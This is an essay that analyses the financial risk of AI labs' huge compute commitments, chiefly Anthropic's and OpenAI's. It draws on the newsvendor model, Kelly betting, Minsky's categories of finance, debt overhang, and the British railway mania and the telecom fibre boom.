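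Amodei asked Patel whether $1 trillion of computing power a year would bring substantially more than $300 billion of it would. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also had the impression that some companies "have not written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand their risks. That view is convenient for Amodei, and a reckless competitor can do a lot of damage even if it goes bankrupt. Its data centres will go on running, and whoever buys them cheaply can sell computing power for less than a careful lab can.

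Suppliers also charge less for long commitments. In the example with a price of $2, a discount that cuts the unit cost from $1 to 80 cents justifies ordering 13% more capacity. According to Nolan, Anthropic expects to replace its expensive short-term computing power with cheaper long-term capacity through Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases equipment in data centres that its partners manage.

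Another reason for Anthropic to reserve capacity early is that its main suppliers are also its competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". In a shortage, a lab without a contract might be unable to buy capacity at any price.

Even without a race, the largest orders tend to come from the labs with the most optimistic forecasts. If five labs make forecasts that are right on average, the highest of the five is probably too high.

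### Should a believer in powerful AI buy more?

Patel thought Anthropic was ordering too little computing power for what Amodei claimed to believe. Amodei expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and is 90% sure it will come within ten. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run one. He argued that people earn about $50 trillion a year in wages worldwide, so a lab that could do much of their work ought to want $10 trillion of computing power by 2029. If established companies were slow to use the AI geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Patel concluded that Anthropic was buying as if AI were ten years away from earning trillions.

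Amodei replied that nobody could produce that much computing power by 2027 anyway. He also thought the industry was building roughly what Patel described. He estimated that it was adding 10–15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026, and that this would triple each year to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year.

Amodei's main reply was that a lab would go bankrupt if it ordered enough computing power for genius-level AI in mid-2027 and the AI arrived in mid-2028. Even after it arrives, revenue will take time. An AI might discover a cure for a disease quickly, but companies would still have to test the drug, get it approved and manufacture it. Amodei still expects AI revenue to reach trillions of dollars a year before 2030.

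Amodei is right that believing in powerful AI does not justify an unlimited order for computing power. Under the newsvendor rule, the right order depends on the chance that customers will be paying by the time the bills start, which can be low even for someone who is sure they will pay eventually. Patel's best point is that if AI can run profitable businesses by itself, a lab can use spare capacity for that instead of waiting for customers, so ordering too much costs it much less. The disagreement is then about how quickly AI could turn spare computing power into cash. Using it for AI research does not help, because a better model brings in no money until somebody pays to use it.

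### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Press reports put Anthropic's commitments at between $475 billion and $900.9 billion. The October figures come from the original prospectus, whose commitments readers added up in different ways. The November figures come from two amendments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) covers the first in detail.

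| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | at least $475 billion | Cloud computing | Kahn |
| October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026–2027 and $125–150 billion of later capacity | Forlini |
| October | up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and leases of chips | Kahn |
| October | roughly $800 billion | All computing commitments | Mowshowitz |
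| 2 November | $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases, including recent ones | EconoTimes |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated | EconoTimes |

The $475 billion excludes Anthropic Direct, whose leases will cost $125.2 billion over five years. Adding those leases and the top estimate of $150 billion for later capacity brings the total to $750 billion, which probably explains Kahn's higher figure. Forlini also excludes the leases, and describes the $417 billion as a deal Anthropic signed on 31 December 2025. That is more likely the date of the accounts, because it is the last day of the accounting year and the money goes to several suppliers under contracts of very different lengths.

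The November totals include leases that have not started and contracts that Anthropic signed after September, so part of the increase since October probably comes from a wider count rather than new orders. The totals leave out computing contracts without a fixed price, on which Anthropic expects to spend another $150–175 billion. With these, its planned spending comes to more than $1 trillion.

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments are about 1.8 times Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending on computing, and the payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. If Anthropic keeps earning $1.70 for each dollar it spends on computing, it will need revenue of about $200 billion a year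 in that period. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) similarly concludes that the company's yearly revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that many of them can use less or cancel with little or no notice, and that contracted future revenue was $10.8 billion in June. Anthropic's total commitments were $750 billion, about 70 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because usage-based customers can stay for years without promising to, but it shows that Anthropic bears nearly all the risk if its demand forecast is wrong.

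Anthropic is trying to share this risk by offering lower prices to large customers who commit to a minimum spend for several years. This can be worthwhile even at a steep discount. Suppose a unit of computing power costs $1 and sells for $2, but has only a 70% chance of being sold. Its expected profit is 40 cents, while a guaranteed sale at $1.80 earns 80 cents.

OpenAI's plans are about as large and cover a shorter period. Its projected spending rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, after the company had presented the lower figure to investors as a more moderate target, according to Stan. The new figure exceeds the revenue that OpenAI's projections imply for the same years, so the plan makes sense only if much of the capacity keeps earning money after 2030. However, the $856 billion is projected spending, not a total of signed contracts, so OpenAI may be able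 to reduce it more easily than Anthropic can reduce its commitments.

### Can a lab cancel, postpone or resell?

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, almost a quarter of the total, can be cancelled or depend on unmet conditions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), these conditions include whether suppliers can raise money, find sites and get regulatory approval. Anthropic may therefore be able to leave a contract if its supplier fails, but not if demand from its own customers falls short. Only $4.3 billion of the payments due in the first year can be cancelled or are conditional.

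The largest cloud contracts require payment even for unused capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that on these terms Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity, so if a data centre opens a year late, payments start late too. That gives Anthropic some relief if demand is also late, but it cannot choose when construction is delayed.

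Anthropic's first contracts with SpaceX, which owns large data centres and a frontier lab, were much more flexible. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is nearly $45 billion over three years, but either company could leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was committed to only about $3.75 billion at any one time. SpaceX could also take its chips back, which would hurt Anthropic most in a shortage.

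By October, further deals had raised the possible total with SpaceX to $120.5 billion through 2029. At $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX alone would account for $15 billion of the first year's payments, far more than the $4.3 billion that Anthropic counts as conditional or cancellable. Either the companies changed the terms or Anthropic counts these contracts differently.

Anthropic can postpone some payments by borrowing from its suppliers. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, promises to pay later, as rent for its chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash as it accrues. If Anthropic used the full amount and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Borrowing on these terms is expensive for a company with plenty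 of cash, but it could help one that was running out.

A lab could also rent its spare capacity to someone else. SpaceX did this when it rented chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own lab. If a lab can recover *s* from each unused unit, the newsvendor rule becomes:

$$F(Q)=\frac{p-c}{p-s}$$

With a price of $2 and a cost of $1, recovering 50 cents on each unused unit raises the optimal chance of having spare capacity from 50% to 67%. Resale therefore justifies larger orders, but only if the lab can count on it. SpaceX found a tenant during a severe shortage, but if demand for AI fell short everywhere, many labs would be trying to rent out chips at once and *s* could fall close to zero. Resale works much better for a lab that has lost customers to a competitor, because the competitor will then need the chips.

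### How long would Anthropic's money last?

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. Williams notes that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves in June. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic (2026) announced receiving $91.6 billion from the offering and another $26.0 billion from seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Added to the September total, that makes about $264 billion before fees.

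The next table shows how long this money would last if Anthropic's revenue stopped growing or fell. In each case, Anthropic pays all its November commitments on time and buys no other computing power. Its other costs stay at about $22 billion a year, their third-quarter level excluding the donation charges. The payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 are spread evenly.

| Yearly revenue from October 2026 | Shortfall in the first year | Yearly shortfall after that | Money left |
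|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | $13 billion | $59 billion | $58 billion at the end of 2030 |
| $60 billion | $33 billion | $80 billion | None by August 2030 |
| $40 billion | $53 billion | $100 billion | None by November 2029 |

Anthropic could therefore go four years without growth and still pay its bills. It could last about three years even if its revenue halved immediately. Amodei said in February that things would have to go pretty badly for Anthropic to get into financial trouble, and that still looks right for the next few years. The table leaves out the $150–175 billion of contracts without a fixed price, but Anthropic could also cut staff and drop some of the conditional contracts. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it expects to need $278 billion of outside money by 2030 even if its revenue grows as planned.

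Anthropic never has to repay the money from its share sale, unlike the money from the Broadcom notes. It also sold the shares at a good time. The price of $83 a share was above the planned range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Anthropic raised $117.6 billion by selling less than 8% of the company. If investors had valued it at a third as much, it would have had to sell about a fifth to raise the same amount.

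Anthropic would find it much harder to raise more money if its revenue fell, because its share price would probably fall too. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so this money may also be unavailable when Anthropic needs it most. The companies that bought shares privately might not help again either, because several of them sell chips or computing power to AI labs and would lose business in the same slump.

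## How can a correct forecast end in bankruptcy?

Investors in a new technology can be right that customers will want it but wrong about when customers will buy, how much they will spend or which companies will earn the money. If the investors have borrowed, a delay of a year or two can bankrupt them.

### Right about demand, wrong about the date

Suppose an asset costs $100 million and earns nothing until demand arrives, when its owner can sell it for $180 million. The owner expects demand at the end of year two, but it arrives at the end of year four. An owner who bought the asset without borrowing still makes $80 million, or about 16% a year.

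A second owner borrows $80 million for three years at 10% interest and invests $36 million. Of this, $20 million goes towards the asset and $16 million stays in the bank to pay two years' interest. If demand had arrived on time, this owner would have sold the asset, repaid the loan and kept $100 million. Instead, at the end of year three, the owner owes $88 million and has no cash. The lender takes the asset and sells it for about the amount of the debt, and the owner loses all $36 million.

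The next table adds two other mistakes. In one, demand arrives on time but is weaker than expected, so the asset sells for $110 million. In the other, demand is as strong as expected, but rivals have built so much capacity that the asset sells for only $70 million.

| What the owner got wrong | Sale price | Result without debt | Result with debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $180 million in year two | +$80 million | +$64 million |
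| Timing | $180 million in year four | +$80 million | −$36 million |
| Size of demand | $110 million in year two | +$10 million | −$6 million |
| Who earns the money | $70 million in year two | −$30 million | −$36 million |

An owner without debt who gets the timing wrong earns a lower annual return but loses no money. For a borrower, the same mistake is as bad as losing the market to competitors.

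### Running out of cash and being worth less than one's debts

A company is illiquid if it cannot make a payment that is due, and insolvent if its debts exceed the value of its assets. At the end of year three, a buyer who wanted a 20% return and knew the asset would sell for $180 million a year later would pay $150 million for it. By that measure, the borrower's assets are worth $62 million more than its debts, so it is illiquid but solvent. It could sell the asset or take out a new loan.

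The difficulty is that buyers and lenders don't know what will happen. Suppose they originally saw an 80% chance of demand in year two, a 10% chance of demand in year four and a 10% chance that it would never come. Once years two and three have passed without demand, the remaining two possibilities are equally likely. If the asset would be worth $30 million as scrap, a buyer who wants a 20% return will now pay, in millions of dollars:

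$$\frac{0.5\times180+0.5\times30}{1.2}=87.5$$

Buyers will pay only $87.5 million for the asset, half a million dollars less than the debt, so the company looks insolvent as well as illiquid. The buyers' reasoning is sound, and they were 90% sure at the beginning that demand would come. Whoever buys the asset at that price makes the profit that its first owner predicted.

Illiquidity and insolvency are easy to distinguish in theory but hard to tell apart in a crisis, because the distinction depends on a forecast that people no longer trust. A company can also be insolvent for years without failing if its income covers the interest on its loans and the principal isn't due until much later.

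### Fixed costs work like debt

A company can have a lot of leverage without borrowing. Suppose it has revenue of $120 million and costs of $100 million. If revenue falls by 20%, to $96 million, its profit or loss depends on how much of its costs it can avoid.

| Costs | Profit on revenue of $120 million | Profit on revenue of $96 million |
|---|---|---|
| All vary with revenue | $20 million | $16 million |
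| Half fixed | $20 million | $6 million |
| All fixed | $20 million | −$4 million |
| All fixed, plus $10 million of interest | $10 million | −$14 million |

Economists call the effect of fixed costs operating leverage. If all costs are fixed and revenue is six times profit, each 1% fall in revenue cuts profit by 6%. Interest adds to this effect, so a company with large fixed costs can afford less debt.

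A lab's purchase commitments are fixed costs too, which is why Amodei could describe a lab bankrupting itself with orders alone. A commitment is less dangerous than a loan of the same size in that the lab gets computing power for its money and may be able to resell it. But a loan also provides cash at the start, some of which the lab can keep in reserve, and the lack of that cash makes a commitment more dangerous in that respect.

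### How much to stake on a good bet

Even an investor with the odds on their side can lose everything by staking too much. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and each win pays as much as the gambler staked. Staking everything on heads each time gives the highest average result, because each dollar bet gains 20 cents on average, but a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing.

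Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, looked for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If a gambler stakes a fraction *f* of their current wealth, a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. With a chance *q* of winning, the long-run growth rate per bet is:

$$g(f)=q\ln(1+f)+(1-q)\ln(1-f)$$

Growth is fastest when a slightly larger stake would no longer increase it:

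$$\frac{q}{1+f}=\frac{1-q}{1-f}\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=2q-1$$

For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the best stake is 20% of wealth. In ten typical bets, with six wins and four losses, a gambler who stakes 20% each time gains 22%. One who stakes 40% loses about 2% over the same ten bets.

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, offered this bet to 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals. Each received $25 and had half an hour, enough for about 300 bets. The table shows how $25 would grow if 180 of 300 bets won and winnings had no limit.

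| Share of wealth staked each time | Average gain per bet | Typical result after 300 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $2,280 |
| 20% | 4% | $10,504 |
| 40% | 8% | $12 |
| 100% | 20% | Nothing |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake, because a few extremely lucky gamblers pull it up while the typical gambler gets poorer. Players in the experiment could win at most $250. Haghani and Dewey calculated that 95% of players should have reached that limit by staking a constant 10–20% of their money on each flip, but only 21% did, and 28% lost practically everything. Although they knew the odds, eighteen players bet too much by staking all their money on a single flip at some point.

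High stakes look better when the gambler can stop early. In simulations, players who staked 40% reached the $250 limit about 70% of the time, even though that stake loses money in a typical long game. An investor who sells at the right moment can also get rich with too much leverage, and others may take this as evidence that the leverage was sensible.

The stake set by Kelly's rule is itself risky. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports 1,000 simulations, each with $1,000 to start and 700 favourable bets. The worst simulation under Kelly's rule ended with $18. Staking half as much reduced the typical final result from about $17,000 to $8,000, but cut the share of simulations that ended without a profit from 13% to under 5%.

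Overconfidence is another reason to stake less, because few people can forecast demand for AI to within five percentage points. If the true chance of winning an even-money bet is 55%, the best stake is 10% of the gambler's money. A gambler who thinks the chance is 60% and stakes 20% has no long-run growth.

Kelly's rule also requires the gambler to reduce the stake after a loss, which a company with fixed commitments can't do. A gambler who always bets 20% of what is left never quite reaches zero. One who starts with $100 and has promised to bet $20 every time is betting a third of their money after losing the first two bets. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, this gambler has a 13% chance of eventually losing everything.

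The economist Paul Samuelson objected that maximising long-run growth is only one possible goal, and Ziemba agrees. Viswanathan (2016), replying to Haghani and Dewey in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, points out that a large stake can also be reasonable if the gambler has money elsewhere. In Kelly's example, a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should bet the whole dollar. A wealthy fund with small stakes in many companies is in a similar position, so it may want each of them to take risks that would be foolish for someone who had invested everything in one. Spreading its money this way protects the fund less if all the companies depend on the same forecast about AI.

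### Why investors leave at the worst moment

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies specialists who invest other people's money in underpriced assets. The specialists know what an asset is worth, but their clients see only whether the fund is making money. After a loss, a client can't tell whether the specialist was unlucky or incompetent, so withdrawing some money is rational.

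In their main example, scaled up here, an asset is certain to be worth $100 eventually. Pessimistic investors have pushed its price down to $90, even though the specialists have put all their money into it. The pessimists then become more pessimistic, and the price falls to about $76. Anyone who buys at $76 will make 31%, compared with 11% at $90, so the specialists would like to buy more. But their clients withdraw an amount equal to a fifth of each loss, so a 10% loss shrinks the fund by 12%. The specialists therefore have to sell about 4% of their holdings at the lower price.

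Four per cent is modest, but the result depends heavily on how readily clients withdraw money after a loss. If a 10% loss shrank the fund by 20%, the price would fall to $72 and the specialists would have to sell a quarter of their holdings. They can protect themselves by holding back some cash at the start. In the original example, this is worthwhile if they think there is more than a 35% chance that the price will fall further before it recovers.

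In 1990–91, fund managers who looked for cheap shares bought heavily into American banks as their share prices fell. Prices kept falling, and many of the managers lost most of their clients' money. They had to sell, which pushed prices down further. Bank shares later earned very high returns, but many of these funds had closed by then.

Some funds avoid the problem by barring withdrawals for a few years. Shleifer and Vishny note that this is uncommon, because clients don't want to be stuck with a bad manager. Lenders often withdraw faster than clients, and usually demand repayment as soon as the collateral is worth little more than the debt.

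A company that owns data centres is safer in one respect than a fund whose investors can withdraw their money. Its shareholders can sell their shares to someone else, but they can't take their money out of the company. However, a company that needs new money every year can fail if investors stop adding more. OpenAI faces this risk until its revenue covers its costs. A company with plenty of cash could benefit from a slump by buying good assets from owners who have to sell quickly.

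### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity make this kind of trouble more likely. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) classifies borrowers by whether their income covers the payments they have promised. For example, a company that borrows $80 million at 10% would need $21.1 million a year to pay off the loan over five years.

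| Type of finance | Yearly income in the example | What the company can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | $25 million | Interest and repayments |
| Speculative | $12 million | Interest, but not repayments |
| Ponzi | $5 million | Not even all the interest |

The hedge borrower needs nothing more from lenders. The speculative borrower has to refinance, repaying old debt with new debt. If the interest rate on the new loan is above 15%, its $12 million no longer covers the interest and it becomes a Ponzi borrower. Until its income rises, a Ponzi borrower can survive only by borrowing more or selling assets.

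Minsky named the last category after the swindler Charles Ponzi, but a Ponzi borrower need not be dishonest. The borrower in the delayed-demand example is a Ponzi borrower from the first day, because the asset earns nothing until it is sold. So is anyone who borrows to build something that cannot earn money until it is finished.

Minsky made two claims, which he called theorems. The first is that an economy is stable if hedge finance dominates, but can become unstable if speculative and Ponzi finance are widespread. The second is that prosperity gradually moves an economy from the stable state to the unstable one. After demand has arrived on time for years, the owners who borrowed the most have earned the most, and cautious lenders have lost business to bolder ones. Minsky saw bankers as "merchants of debt" who profit by inventing new ways to lend.

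Minsky also argued that businesses' profits depend on how much businesses invest, because one company's spending is another's revenue. In his simplest model, total profits equal total investment. Companies can meet their debts partly because other companies keep investing, and they may all fall short together if investment stops. Nvidia is a parallel in AI, because its profits come largely from its customers' capital expenditure.

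The 1992 paper states these theorems without proving them, and it gives no way to tell when a boom will end. The theorems describe a tendency, which governments can weaken by supporting incomes and lending in a crisis. Minsky's three categories are still useful for judging a single borrower, because they classify a borrower by which payments it can make from its own income.

### Debt that blocks good investments

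Debt can damage a company long before it misses a payment. In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1976), an early version of his 1977 article, Myers showed that debt can lead owners to refuse an investment worth more than it costs.

Suppose the borrower in the earlier example still owes $88 million, but the asset is now worth only $60 million. A $20 million upgrade would raise its value to $95 million, a net gain of $15 million, so an owner without debt would pay for it. The indebted owner would pay $20 million and keep only the $7 million left after repaying the lender, so the upgrade doesn't happen.

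Both would be better off if the lender reduced the debt to $70 million. The lender would then receive $70 million instead of $60 million, and the owner would spend $20 million to keep $25 million. But the lender has to trust the owner's estimate of what the upgrade is worth, and the owner has a reason to understate it to get a larger reduction. Myers called such negotiations "not impossible, merely costly". Hackbarth and Mauer (2009) find that the order in which lenders are repaid can also reduce the conflict.

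The same problem limits how much a company can borrow in the first place. Suppose its only asset is the chance to invest $100 million next year in something equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $200 million. Without debt, it will invest whenever the value exceeds $100 million, and the chance to do so is worth $25 million today, ignoring interest. If it promises lenders *P* million dollars, its owners will invest only when the value exceeds 100 + *P*. Lenders then receive *P* with a probability of (100 − *P*)/200, so the loan is worth:

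$$D=\frac{P(100-P)}{200}$$

The company can borrow at most $12.5 million, which it does by promising to repay $50 million (*P* = 50). If it promises $80 million instead, it can borrow only $8 million, because its owners are more likely to abandon the investment. Borrowing the maximum also cuts the value of the whole company, debt included, from $25 million to $18.75 million.

Myers concluded that companies should borrow more against assets they already have than against opportunities they may take later. In *Real Options, Taxes and Financial Leverage*, Myers and Read (2020) find that the right level of debt for a growth opportunity is almost always negative, which means holding cash. Conditions in loan contracts can help, but Long and Malitz argue that they work poorly when a company's opportunities are intangible and hard for outsiders to observe.

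A frontier lab fits that description because much of its value lies in models it has not yet trained, and lenders can't easily judge its research plans. Anthropic's decision to raise money by selling shares therefore makes sense. But large purchase commitments can create the same problem as debt. New investors would hesitate to fund promising research at a struggling lab if most of the benefit would go to the lab's computing suppliers.

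### The case for borrowing

One advantage of debt is that it disciplines managers, because interest payments leave them less money to waste. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers with more cash than their good projects need tend to waste it, because they gain power and pay when a company grows. American oil companies kept exploring in the early 1980s even though they already had too much capacity. By some estimates Jensen cites, each dollar they spent on exploration and development produced no more than 90 cents of value.

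The hyperscalers' managers might also be spending too much, since their older businesses bring in plenty of cash. But Jensen recommended that companies borrow and give the money to shareholders, which leaves managers less to spend, whereas borrowing to build more data centres gives them more. Jensen also thought debt's discipline mattered less for fast-growing companies without spare cash, because they regularly have to persuade investors to give them more money.

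Debt also lowers taxes, because companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profits. At a tax rate of 21%, a loan at 10% interest costs a profitable company 7.9% after tax. A company without profits gets no immediate benefit.

Lenders accept a lower return than shareholders because they are paid first. That makes debt look cheap, but borrowing leaves shareholders with more of the risk, so they want a higher return. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that in an idealised market without taxes or bankruptcy costs, these effects cancel out and the mix of debt and shares makes no difference to a company's value. In practice, many companies follow a "pecking order" that Myers (1984) describes in *Capital Structure Puzzle*. They use their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares last. A company's debt then mostly reflects how much outside money it has needed,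 and is a poor guide to how much debt it can safely carry.

The strongest argument for borrowing in the delayed-demand example is limited liability, which means owners can't lose more than they invested. If demand never comes and the asset is worth only $30 million, an owner without debt loses $70 million, while an owner who borrowed loses $36 million and the lender bears much of the rest.

The borrower's bet may therefore be sensible for an investor who has other money. Suppose there is a 60% chance that demand arrives on time and a 40% chance that the borrower loses everything. A win earns $64 million on a stake of $36 million, so Kelly's rule gives a stake of 37.5% of wealth. An investor with $100 million could reasonably put in $36 million. An investor who had only $36 million and kept putting all of it into projects like this one would have an 8% chance of surviving five of them.

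### When is leverage safe?

The borrower in the example failed because it needed new money before demand arrived and nobody would lend it enough. The next table compares ways of avoiding this. The owner with $20 million of debt can replace the loan at the same interest rate in year three, because even the asset's scrap value would cover the debt.

| Financing | Owner's investment | Yearly return if demand is on time | Yearly return if it is two years late |
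|---|---|---|---|
| No debt | $100 million | 34% | 16% |
| $20 million due in year three, cash for two years' interest | $84 million | 38% | 17% |
| $80 million due in year four, cash for three years' interest | $44 million | 57% | 20% |
| $80 million due in year three, cash for two years' interest | $36 million | 67% | Loses everything |

With a loan that lasts one year longer and $8 million more in the bank, the owner earns 20% a year instead of losing the whole investment. But this protects the owner only against a delay of this length, and the owner would still fail if demand came in year six. The owner with $20 million of debt could keep refinancing for as long as the debt stayed below the scrap value.

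Borrowing is safest when existing income covers the debt payments. Jensen notes that investors who borrow heavily to buy companies look for stable businesses with plenty of cash and little need to grow. A finished data centre with a long lease can come close to this, provided the tenant can pay for the life of the loan. A half-built one without a tenant is much riskier, even if its owner is right about AI.

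Safer financing also lowers the return when everything goes well. Until the end of year two, the owner with the smallest reserve seems to have made the best choice, and a more cautious competitor may struggle to explain to its investors why it earns less.

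## What happened to investors in railways and telecoms?

Investors in Britain's railways in the 1840s and America's telecoms networks in the late 1990s were right that people would use them, but many lost most of their money. The railways cost more than planned and earned less. The telecoms companies borrowed to lay far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and when they went bankrupt, some of their networks sold for a few cents per dollar of the original cost.

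### Why busy railways earned so little

British railways took in £6 million in 1845. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) calculates that investors' building plans made sense only if revenue reached about £60 million by 1850–52. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million. It passed £60 million in the mid-1870s, by which time the network had more than doubled in length, and reached £109 million in 1905. Investors were right that revenue would grow, but in 1852 it was a quarter of what their plans required, and it reached the required level more than 20 years late. At an interest rate of 5%, a 23-year delay reduces the present value of a pound to about 33 pence.

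Railway promoters hired "traffic takers", who counted the people and goods already moving along a route by road and canal. Their forecasts had been very accurate in the 1830s. For the lines of the 1840s they predicted profits of about 7% of the capital, which proved too optimistic, although investors had dismissed it as too cautious. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30–40% lower than forecast. The table applies these errors to a railway that was planned to cost £1 million, assuming a 35% revenue shortfall.

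| What went wrong | Cost | Yearly revenue | Yearly profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £1.0 million | £117,000 | £70,000 | 7.0% |
| Construction cost | £1.5 million | £117,000 | £70,000 | 4.7% |
| Running costs | £1.0 million | £117,000 | £58,000 | 5.8% |
| Revenue | £1.0 million | £76,000 | £46,000 | 4.6% |
| All three | £1.5 million | £76,000 | £38,000 | 2.5% |

Any one of these errors alone would have left shareholders with more than the return on British government bonds, which paid about 3%, but all three together left them with less. Forecasters in the 1830s had predicted profits of 10–15%, and the same three errors would still have left a return of 3.6–5.4%.

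The East Anglian Railway did even worse. Its promoters planned 87 miles of track for £764,400 and expected revenue of £93,074 a year. By the end of 1848 they had spent £1,247,382 on 68 miles. Revenue in 1855 was £46,694, less than 4% of that sum, before paying for coal or staff.

Competition made things worse, as several companies often proposed lines between the same towns. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) quotes the historian William Quinn as saying that the boom left Britain with "a very inefficiently designed rail network". *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) shows that the network tripled in length between 1844 and 1851 while yearly revenue per mile fell from £3,280 to £2,220. Profits also plummeted at well-run companies with profitable lines, because they had built branches and bought other railways.

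### Buying a railway in instalments

Most shareholders in new railways paid a small deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company asked for it, in requests known as calls. *Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell, 2010) reports that by the end of 1845 shareholders had paid £15.6 million of the £158 million they had promised to 186 new companies. That was enough to build about 18 of the 186 railways.

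Deposits gave investors leverage even if they never borrowed. Suppose an investor has paid £10 towards a £100 share, and the market value of a fully paid share rises to £107. The partly paid share now sells for £17, a gain of 70%. If the fully paid share falls to £93 instead, the investor loses 70%. Campbell finds that people who bought new railway shares in 1845 and sold them on the first day of trading roughly doubled their money on average, whereas they would have made about 7% if they had paid in full.

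The railways then called on shareholders for payment, and those who didn't pay could lose their shares or face a lawsuit. Campbell examined 971 of these calls and found that a share fell by an average of 9.7% in the week of a call, compared with other railway shares. Over five weeks the average fall was only 4.7%, so part of the first week's fall was probably a temporary effect of investors selling to raise cash.

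Railway share prices fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, points out that construction spending kept rising until 1847. A half-built railway earned nothing, so it made sense to finish one even for a poor return. Parliament approved about 9,800 miles of new lines between 1844 and 1848, and companies had built about half of them by the early 1850s.

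Historians disagree about whether the investors were irrational. Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 anyone could have seen that the forecasts were impossible, because they required railway revenue to exceed 10% of GDP. Campbell replies that the shares were not overpriced. To match the dividends on other shares, the new railways had to pay about 5.3% of their cost each year. Their prospectuses promised 7.9% on average, and established railways were paying up to 7.2%. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) finds that investors predicted dividends well in the short term but not further ahead. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner) finds that very few investors were naive and that railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors.

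Both sides could be largely right. The share prices were reasonable given what promoters forecast the railways would earn, but the forecasts were wrong. To see that, an investor had to compare the whole industry's plans with the size of the economy, because comparing share prices with promised dividends would not have revealed it.

### Who lost money on the railways, and who gained?

Many people blamed George Hudson, the "Railway King", who paid dividends out of newly raised capital and had companies he controlled buy his own shares at inflated prices. Odlyzko thinks such frauds hid the low returns for a while but did not cause them. Construction costs stayed high even after investors hired professional accountants to check the books.

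The losses fell mainly on ordinary shareholders. Charlotte Brontë's shares in one of Hudson's railways fell from a peak of £120 to £20. Charles Darwin's shares in the larger London and North Western had lost only about 55% at that point. The big established companies survived because their original routes still earned money. Investors who had lent to them, or who held preference shares with a prior claim on profits, nearly always did well. So did the shareholders of smaller railways that the big companies had bought or leased at high prices.

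Patient investors did not always earn a good return. Those who held on to their railway shares from the smaller boom of the 1830s eventually earned more than government bonds paid, which encouraged investors in the 1840s to treat falling share prices as temporary. But *How good was the profitability of British railways, 1870–1912?* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2010) finds that the major companies generally earned less than their cost of capital after the mid-1870s. By then, revenue had reached the level that investors had hoped for in 1845, but most of the benefit went to passengers and businesses.

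This is common with new technology. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

### Did internet traffic double every hundred days?

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to new competitors just as internet use was starting to grow rapidly. Several companies built national fibre-optic networks at the same time, and many of them justified the expense by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. That is growth of about 12.5-fold a year, or 2,000-fold over three years.

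Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that traffic actually grew by about 100% a year, or eightfold over three years. The claim of faster growth had been roughly true for a short time, as traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996. People kept repeating it for years after growth slowed.

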